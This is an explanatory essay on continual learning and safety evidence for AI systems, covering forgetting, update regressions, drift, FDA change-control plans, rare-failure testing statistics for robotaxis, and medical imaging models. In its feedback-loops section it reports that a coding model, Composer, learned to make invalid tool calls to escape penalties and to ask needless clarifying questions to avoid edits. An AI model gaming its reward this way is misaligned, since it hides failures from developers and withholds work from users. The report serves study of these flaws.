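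### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. A model with two parameters is enough to produce it. Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle with a force of

w₁ + w₂x

where x is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. The right force is 0.4 on wet roads and 0.8 on dry ones. Developers first train the model only on wet roads, starting with both parameters at zero. Gradient descent raises both equally, to 0.2, and the car brakes correctly in the wet. They then train it only on dry roads. Now w₂ has no effect on the output, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 0.8. The car brakes correctly in the dry, but on wet roads it now brakes with a force of 1.0 and skids.

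Forgetting was avoidable here, because w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.4 give the right force on both kinds of road. Developers have three main remedies for forgetting.

Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. In the braking example, this leads to the parameters that work on both roads.

They can instead penalise changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by minimising

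L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no old data during retraining, but it treats each parameter separately. In the braking example, it has no way to find that lowering w₂ would make up for raising w₁, so it settles for a compromise.

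The remaining option is to keep the old parameters fixed and train a separate module for the new task. This works if the system can select the right module for each case.

| Training | Force on dry road (correct: 0.8) | Force on wet road (correct: 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Then dry roads only | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Then dry roads, with replay | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Then dry roads, with penalty (λ = 1, F = 1) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
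| Then dry roads, in a separate module | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same pattern in a small language model that learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. Before each new task, they then froze a copy of the model and had it write examples of the earlier tasks to use as replay data. Training on these examples along with the new task eliminated the forgetting.

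They also trained a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To protect its other abilities, they penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself. This almost entirely prevented a loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes in its predictions on another model's public training text worked equally well. But when they replaced the penalty with training to predict that public text, the model lost more accuracy than with no replay, perhaps because the text was new to it.

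Replay works only when a model has spare capacity. In the replay experiments, a model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without that loss. Larger models also forgot less, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models retain rare tasks better. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheap to run, but these models have the least room for later additions. Most of the replay experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they do not show what happens after dozens of updates.

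Companies that adapt someone else's model often cannot replay its original training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that developers keep most of this data partly or fully secret, and proposes making smaller parameter updates when the loss is high. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. The developers replayed some of that data along with text generated by the model itself, which was steered towards abilities they wanted to keep, such as following instructions.

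When a system uses separate modules, its results depend on choosing the right one. *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (2026) compares methods on six image benchmarks. The two methods that were best at matching an image to its task had average forgetting of 1.9% and 2.6%, compared with 20.2% for a method that accumulated all its changes in one model.

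The evidence on small additions to a fixed network conflicts. In a test by Marek and colleagues, networks with such additions learned less and forgot more than networks retrained in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues found that their R2SE method, which uses such additions, caused much less forgetting than retraining a driving model's whole planning component by trial and error. But R2SE also mixes in ordinary scenes and can switch back to the original model, so the additions may not account for the whole difference. EWC limited forgetting in the same driving test but left the largest share of hard scenes unsolved, a compromise much like the one in the braking example.

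### Why rare skills are the most exposed

If ten million training examples include 100 of a rare skill and developers replay a random 1% of the data, they will replay one example of the skill on average, with a 37% chance of replaying none. Model-generated replay data has the same problem, because the model seldom produces rare material.

The other remedies also favour common skills. EWC averages a parameter's importance over the old data, so a parameter that matters only for one input in 100,000 gets almost no protection. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that stores new knowledge in memory slots that the new data use heavily and other data seldom use. Models trained this way learned more and forgot less than fully retrained ones, but a seldom-used slot may hold a rare skill rather than be free.

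Average test scores then fail to reveal the loss, because rare inputs barely affect them. For example, Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Llama model by its average accuracy on three general tests, a measure that would not detect the loss of a rare skill.

Developers who know about a rare skill can protect it by keeping all of its examples for replay. If there are 100, they add only 0.1% to a replay set of 100,000. *Frequency-Aware Continual Learning for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that measures the loss on every stored example after each round of training and uses it to set how often that example is replayed. But high losses can also come from wrong labels. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes that counting how often a model forgets an example does not separate rare examples from mislabelled ones.

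Stored examples also help with repairs. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored an ability that had seemed lost. The knowledge was still in the network, but the model had stopped using it. Until someone notices and repairs the fault, the effect on users is the same as if the knowledge were gone.

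### Update regressions

An update regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96% but breaks 1% of the cases that were previously correct. In a million cases, the update would fix 19,500 errors and introduce 9,500 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 940,500 | 9,500 | 950,000 |
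| Old version wrong | 19,500 | 30,500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 960,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

The update fixes 19,500 cases and breaks 9,500, so nearly a quarter of the new version's errors are new. If a broken case does more than about 2.05 times as much harm as a fixed case prevents, the update makes the system more dangerous. The 9,500 broken cases could include every stopped school bus in the data. New errors can also be worse than old ones because users have learned to rely on the system in cases it used to get right.

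To find regressions, developers have to run the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs and compare the results case by case. Liu and colleagues measured regressions with a "forget rate", the share of test cases in which a model scores lower than its previous version. R2SE's forget rate was 41% lower than with full retraining by trial and error. The rate counts both slightly less comfortable rides and new collisions, so it does not show how many declines were dangerous.

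Comparing each version only with the previous one allows performance to decline gradually. If developers tolerate a loss of half a percentage point on a slice at each update, performance on that slice can fall by five points over ten updates, even though every update passes its comparison. The FDA therefore recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version.

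### Drift

Drift is a change in the world that makes old data a worse guide. Sometimes new kinds of input appear while the old ones remain. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this using five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Factories kept using earlier configurations as new ones arrived, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. Continual-learning methods reduced cost indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

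In other cases the right answer changes, and replay becomes harmful. Suppose a city bans a turn at a junction, and 900 of the 1,000 recordings of drivers there show the turn. A model that imitates all the recordings equally will give the turn a probability of 90%. Developers have to delete or relabel the recordings that show it. A blanket rule, such as deleting everything older than a year, works for common scenes but may remove the only examples of a rare hazard that has not changed.

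Drift in rare cases is also hard to notice. Suppose a system always fails on a certain kind of input, and that kind goes from one in 100,000 inputs to one in 10,000. Average accuracy falls by about 0.009 percentage points, which is too small to notice on a dashboard. But at ten million uses a day, these failures rise from 100 to 1,000 a day.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's own actions affect the data it later learns from. Cursor's engineers originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Its failures on those tasks then disappeared from the training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

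Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect with real users than in simulated tests. That is plausible for common behaviour, but users can react only to failures they notice.

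Successful warnings can cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 hospital patients show the same early signs, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. An alert leads to treatment that prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40, so the records show only 10 deteriorations. A model retrained on these records without accounting for the treatment will estimate the risk at 10%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, the model will stop warning about these patients, and 40 in every 100 will deteriorate.

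The same thing can happen when a safety driver prevents a crash and the log records an uneventful trip. Developers can label the takeover as a possible failure and simulate what the car would have done. When a driverless car makes a mistake that nobody reports, they have no takeover to label. Retraining on the recorded behaviour as if it were correct could strengthen the fault.

### The US rule for medical devices

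A maker of a medical device normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA's detailed recommendations divide a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether people or software will install them.
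- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the criteria that each change has to meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this structure. The recommendations are not binding, but the law requires changes to stay within the device's intended use. Under the protocol, a maker must not release a change that fails its criteria unless the maker traces the failure to a cause outside the plan and the change passes a new test. A plan can also cover retraining with more data from a patient group that previously had too little, which could help with rare cases. But FDA generally wants test data to represent the intended patients,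 and a representative sample of ordinary size contains few patients with any given rare condition.

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of these plans publicly covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the total number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450.

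*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The devices' public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or state how much drift would trigger retraining. Makers may have given the FDA these details privately, but hospitals cannot check them.

### Evidence on rare cases

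Retraining has most clearly reduced rare failures when developers chose examples of a known failure, kept ordinary examples in the training data and scored the rare cases separately. Xia and colleagues did this for walking routes and Cheng and colleagues for lorries carrying trees, but each group retrained only once, in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues came closer to continued learning by giving R2SE its training data in five portions, and driving scores improved at every stage. However, they divided the data at random, so the test included no drift. Recent data alone may not be enough, since GraphCast still forecast the record-breaking weather of 2020 less accurately than a physics-based model, even after fine-tuning on data from that year.

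The published results from deployed systems are mostly averages. An update to Composer increased the share of its edits that programmers kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Cursor also retrains Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares users bad suggestions but does not show that the model can handle more kinds of code.

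The Bosch result is closer to a measure of harm because it counts costs, but total cost can fall even as the model gets worse at predicting a rare breakdown. To show that continued learning reduces rare failures in use, a company would have to test each successive version on the same categories of rare cases and publish declines as well as gains.

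## How much testing it takes to show that rare failures are rare

When a new version passes a test without failing, the fault may be gone, or the test may not have triggered it. Engineers can use statistics to calculate how long a test without failures must be to make the second explanation unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

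(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

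The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of this length would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe.

### Matching human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

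It takes far more driving to show a modest improvement. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at

n = λ₁ [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 limits the risk of missing a real improvement to 20%. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. For cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

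Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. For cars that are 80% safer, the test would need about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths. This figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small.

Critics have called the assumption of 100 cars unrealistic, and Waymo alone had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The safety researcher Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied to one critic that Kalra and Paddock asked what a company can show before mass operation begins. A good record afterwards cannot settle that question, because the public has already taken the risk by then.

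### Small counts and percentage reductions

Companies usually report safety as a percentage reduction from a human benchmark. If failures occur independently at a constant rate and the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly x failures is e^−m mˣ/x!, the Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval excludes values of m so low that the probability of x or more failures is below 2.5%, and values so high that the probability of x or fewer failures is below 2.5%.

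In each row of this table, the system has 90% fewer failures than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

| Failures observed | Expected for human drivers | 95% interval for the count | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 44% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 71% to 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 82% to 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 81 to 122 | 88% to 92% |

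Waymo calculates that once the human-driver benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more miles to it hardly narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes.

When the observed count is zero, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from 0 to 3.7. (The upper end is above 3 because this interval allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.) Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it recorded none. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance at the benchmark rate, so the data are compatible with anything from no risk to almost twice the human rate.

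Percentage reductions close to 100 also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. That puts the remaining risk between 1% and 13% of the human rate, a thirteenfold range.

### Checking a fix

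Suppose a robotaxi used to drive past 1% of the stopped school buses it met, and engineers believe they have fixed the fault. A run of 100 clean encounters is weak evidence, because the unrepaired car would have had a 37% chance of the same result. After 299 clean encounters, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

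clean encounters. If the car meets a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, that takes about 3 million miles. For a hazard that it meets every 100,000 miles, it takes 300 million.

One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters, and two raise it to about 6,300. A good fix can also fail the test. If the new rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, the chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure is 22%. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Engineers should choose the length of the test and the permitted number of failures in advance, because they are more likely to pass a bad system if they extend the test after every failure until the result looks good.

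### Where the assumptions fail

Test encounters are rarely independent. If the 3,000 encounters involve only 30 buses, and the car responds to each bus the same way every time, the test amounts to 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% rather than 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study failures that cluster, as when a car enters conditions it handles poorly and stays in them. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. They find that assuming runs are independent can make safety claims too optimistic, though sometimes it does no harm. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which a record with no failures cannot provide.

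The mix of conditions also changes between testing and use. Suppose a car fails in one in 1,000 encounters in rain and one in 100,000 in dry weather. If rain accounts for 2% of encounters in the test and 20% in later use, the same car fails about seven times as often in use as in the test.

Each software release is also partly a new system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* argues that test evidence must come from the same version of the software, and that carrying it over from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month, no version accumulates more than 10 million miles. Even with no deaths, that is only enough to show a death rate below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit about 28 times the human rate.

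A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in one slice. Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment are 82% below the benchmark overall, but its 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, are too few to establish a reduction in that type. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each of 20 slices takes about 60,000 encounters without a failure.

Combining the bounds for separate slices creates another problem, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. If a system has 300 failure-free encounters in each of ten equally common slices, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in each slice, and the average of these bounds is also 1%. Pooling all 3,000 encounters gives a bound of 0.1% for the system as a whole. Both calculations are valid, but the 0.1% bound does not apply to each slice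 separately.

Slices do not help if the log does not record what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. Suppose it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. If none of the four was a missed hazard, the upper bound on the rate of missed hazards is 6 in 100,000, but if all four were, it is 18 in 100,000. They show that a log with only the total number of errors can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. Classifying the errors is also hard because someone has to work out what would have happened without the intervention, as with takeovers by safety drivers.

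### Near-misses and other surrogate events

A surrogate event is a more frequent event that stands in for the rare one. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash are enough to show that a driverless car matches the human crash rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argues for counting crashes because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and will still be in driverless cars.

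This works only if the ratio of crashes to deaths stays roughly the same. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers, but whose crashes are three times as likely to kill, causes 50% more deaths. The human benchmark is also less certain for minor crashes than for fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. A car with 250 crashes over the same distance would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second.

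Near-misses and takeovers by safety drivers are more frequent still, but their link to serious harm is weaker. Takeovers can become rarer because the car has improved or because its drivers have come to trust it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that extrapolating the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but not for safety claims. Some rare failures also come without warning. For example, a car that does not detect a mattress may never have had a near-miss with one before.

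### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of rare scenes in a day without endangering anyone, and importance sampling can correct for how often it shows them. But more runs do not make the simulator more realistic. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) divide the gap between simulated and real estimates into three parts: chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the road tests, and the simulator's own bias. More data reduce the chance variation but not the bias.

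In their worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it. A further 50,000 runs then give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

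That narrow interval applies to the simulator. The real rate may differ by two points, so it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. A tolerance of two points is useless for rare failures. If a car fails in one of 10,000 real scenarios, 500 road tests will probably contain no failures, and a simulator that can never produce the failure will then appear to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept that agreement on a small sample cannot validate a simulator, although a mismatch is good evidence against it. To validate a simulator, developers also need evidence about its physical models and how they built it.

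### Evidence from before the test

No company starts a road test knowing nothing about its car. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use what they already know without specifying a probability for every possible failure rate. They state only, for example, that they are 90% confident that the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is at least

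θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the confidence before the test. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues applies this to the human death rate, with a goal of one hundredth of that rate. If θ is 90%, the requirement falls from 275 million clean miles to 69 million. If θ is 10%, it rises to 476 million. In the school-bus example, with a goal of 0.01%, the same two values of θ give about 830 and 5,700 clean encounters instead of 2,995.

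The method can also use evidence from one version to assess the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The old version's record cannot remove the 20% doubt, because the new version could be dangerous even if the old one was safe.

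Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study the same car moving from winter to summer driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. They leave software changes for future work.

The main objection is that the amount of testing required depends heavily on θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a loss of power or a sensor failure, but 90% confidence that a retrained model will now recognise a rare scene is much harder to justify.

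Companies can also build confidence in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections (2025)* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a period of safe operation with a few cars supports a claim about a somewhat longer period with more cars. This limits the damage if the initial confidence was misplaced, but the first passengers and the people around them still bear that risk.

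### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Because it can combine road tests with simulation, engineering analysis and limits on the conditions the system operates in, it is the best available way to justify a release before crash statistics exist. Waymo uses one to decide whether a software version is ready, and later checks that process against its crash record.

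Recent papers describe ways to keep safety cases valid as models change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* proposes comparing each version with the last, monitoring performance against alert thresholds and keeping the ability to restore the old version. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles (2025)*, which includes a case study of the British company Wayve's driving system, calls for analysing how each update affects safety.

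However, a safety case cannot supply missing evidence. If nobody knows how often the car misreads a road worker's sign, that part of the safety case has to rest on a judgement, usually made by the company that wants to release the car. Monitoring after release corrects such judgements slowly. If a failure normally occurs once a year across the fleet, a doubling to two a year could go unnoticed for several years.

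### One model in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another. Suppose 10,000 of them meet a new kind of road sign on the same day, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. The number who misread it will be about 100, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose 10,000 robotaxis share one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model misreads the sign. The expected number of errors is still 100, but probably either none of the robotaxis will misread the sign or all 10,000 will.

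Every car with the same software has the same failure region, the set of inputs on which the model fails. The cars still differ in their positions, lighting and dirty sensors, so not every car will make the mistake at every sign. But a larger fleet does not provide independent tests of the design, and its clean record before the sign appeared is little evidence of how the cars will respond to it. Strigini compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most types have low accident rates, but regulators have to judge in advance whether a new type is one of the few that will kill many passengers before engineers correct a design defect.

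Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one report of the misread sign can lead to a fix for every car. When an update introduces the fault, a staged release limits how many cars have it. If a tenth of the cars have the new version when the sign appears, at most 1,000 will misread it.

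## Medical AI on rare diseases and unusual patients

An untreated collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can kill a patient. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model can learn to use the tube as a sign of a collapsed lung. It will then work well on patients who already have a drain but badly on those who still need treatment.

### Hidden stratification

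Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this fault in a research model that was not in clinical use. Its data came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but no labels for chest drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then recorded by hand which test patients with pneumothorax had a drain.

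| Patients with pneumothorax | Share of cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC is a little lower than the two groups imply, and would be about 0.91 if all three AUCs used the same comparison patients.

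The label "pneumothorax" hid the problem in both training and testing because it covered patients with and without chest drains. In training, a model that looked for the drain got most cases right. In testing, patients with drains accounted for 80% of the score on pneumothorax cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, in which one label covers several groups of patients and the model does worse on a group that nobody has labelled separately. More X-rays of the same mix would probably not help, because four in five of the new cases would also have drains.

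Rarity mattered more for a research model that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are breaks through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 misses. In a set of limb X-rays, by contrast, the rarest of three groups was the easiest to detect. The AUC was 0.98 for metal hardware, which was present in 11% of abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43%. The original labels had marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal.

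Automatic slice discovery can find some of these groups. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal activity, 84% of the cases in a low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. The same method failed to separate the groups of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why this grouping can fail, which is that networks learn to ignore differences in how an X-ray was taken, even when those differences cause errors.

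### The long-tailed chest X-ray challenges

CXR-LT is a series of research competitions on rare findings in chest X-rays. None of the entries was a product in clinical use. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which teams trained models on 142,928 X-rays from a Spanish collection, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The test covered 30 categories and used 1,400 X-rays that radiologists had checked.

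The main metric was average precision. For each finding, the test images are ranked from highest to lowest by the model's score. At each image that shows the finding, precision is the share of images up to that point that show it, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the frequency of the finding.

| Frequency of the finding | First place | Second place | Third place | Sixth place |
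|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.780 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 | 0.568 |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 | 0.281 |
| Rare (0.1% to 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.157 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.038 |

All the models did much worse on rare findings than on common ones, although most teams had reweighted or resampled the training data. Part of the drop comes from the performance measure, because even a random ranking scores lower on a rarer finding.

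The winner's score of 0.826 on very rare findings rests on very few images. For hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid around the lung, the six teams scored 1.000, 0.167, 0.013, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.003. A single test image would produce such scores, because average precision is then 1 divided by the image's rank. If the winning model had ranked that image second instead of first, its average over the six very rare findings would have been 0.743.

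A good ranking also does not guarantee that a model will flag a case. At its fixed threshold, the winning model detected on average only 30% of the cases of each finding. Small shifts, changes of scale and added noise in the images lowered its overall score from 0.585 to 0.529.

A separate task covered six findings for which the teams had no labelled training images. The best model averaged 0.432. It scored 0.878 on scoliosis, a curved spine, but 71% of the test images showed scoliosis, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.71. It scored 0.023 on infarction, which was present in 3 of 384 images. These scores cannot be compared with those in *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) to measure progress, because the organisers changed both the images and the labels.

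### What 3.5 million X-rays improved

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, measured how the number of training scans affects a model's performance. They started with two public research models: MedImageInsight, which learns from X-rays paired with reports, and RAD-DINO, which learns from images alone. They trained each further on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They then froze the models and trained a small classifier for each finding, always on the same labelled images.

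MedImageInsight's average score rose in proportion to the number of X-rays to the power 0.012, and RAD-DINO's to the power 0.004. At the higher exponent, ten times as many X-rays raise the score by about 3%. A 10% rise would take roughly 3,000 times as many, or about 10 billion X-rays starting from 3.5 million. Even these small gains are not due to data alone, since the models also trained about 120 times as long on the largest set as on the smallest.

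The average conceals large differences between findings. The table gives MedImageInsight's scores out of 100, on a measure close to average precision.

| Finding | Share of X-rays | Public version | After 3.5 million more X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 12.9% | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Fluid around the lung | 10.4% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.6% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
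| Enlarged pulmonary artery | 0.6% | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |

The four findings present in fewer than 1% of X-rays gained 3.4 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the four present in more than 10%. More data of the same mix therefore helped with the less common findings, though most of their scores stayed low. Some of the gain comes from adapting to Mayo's own images, because 30,000 of them were enough for MedImageInsight to beat its public version. Even enlarged lymph nodes had thousands of labelled examples, so the result may not hold for conditions with only a few.

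The models stopped improving on other tasks, including reporting misplaced tubes, where performance levelled off quickly. Ilse and colleagues attribute this to the small share of misplaced tubes in the data. On a public set of X-rays from outside Mayo, RAD-DINO's score fell from 60.2 to 57.7 after training on all the Mayo images, perhaps because it had lost some of what it had learned earlier. Ilse and colleagues conclude that simply collecting more scans is not effective and recommend concentrating on the findings that models handle worst.

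### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, which is in clinical use, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It runs inside the patient-record software of Epic, an American company. Its first version used the same fixed formula everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which that version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

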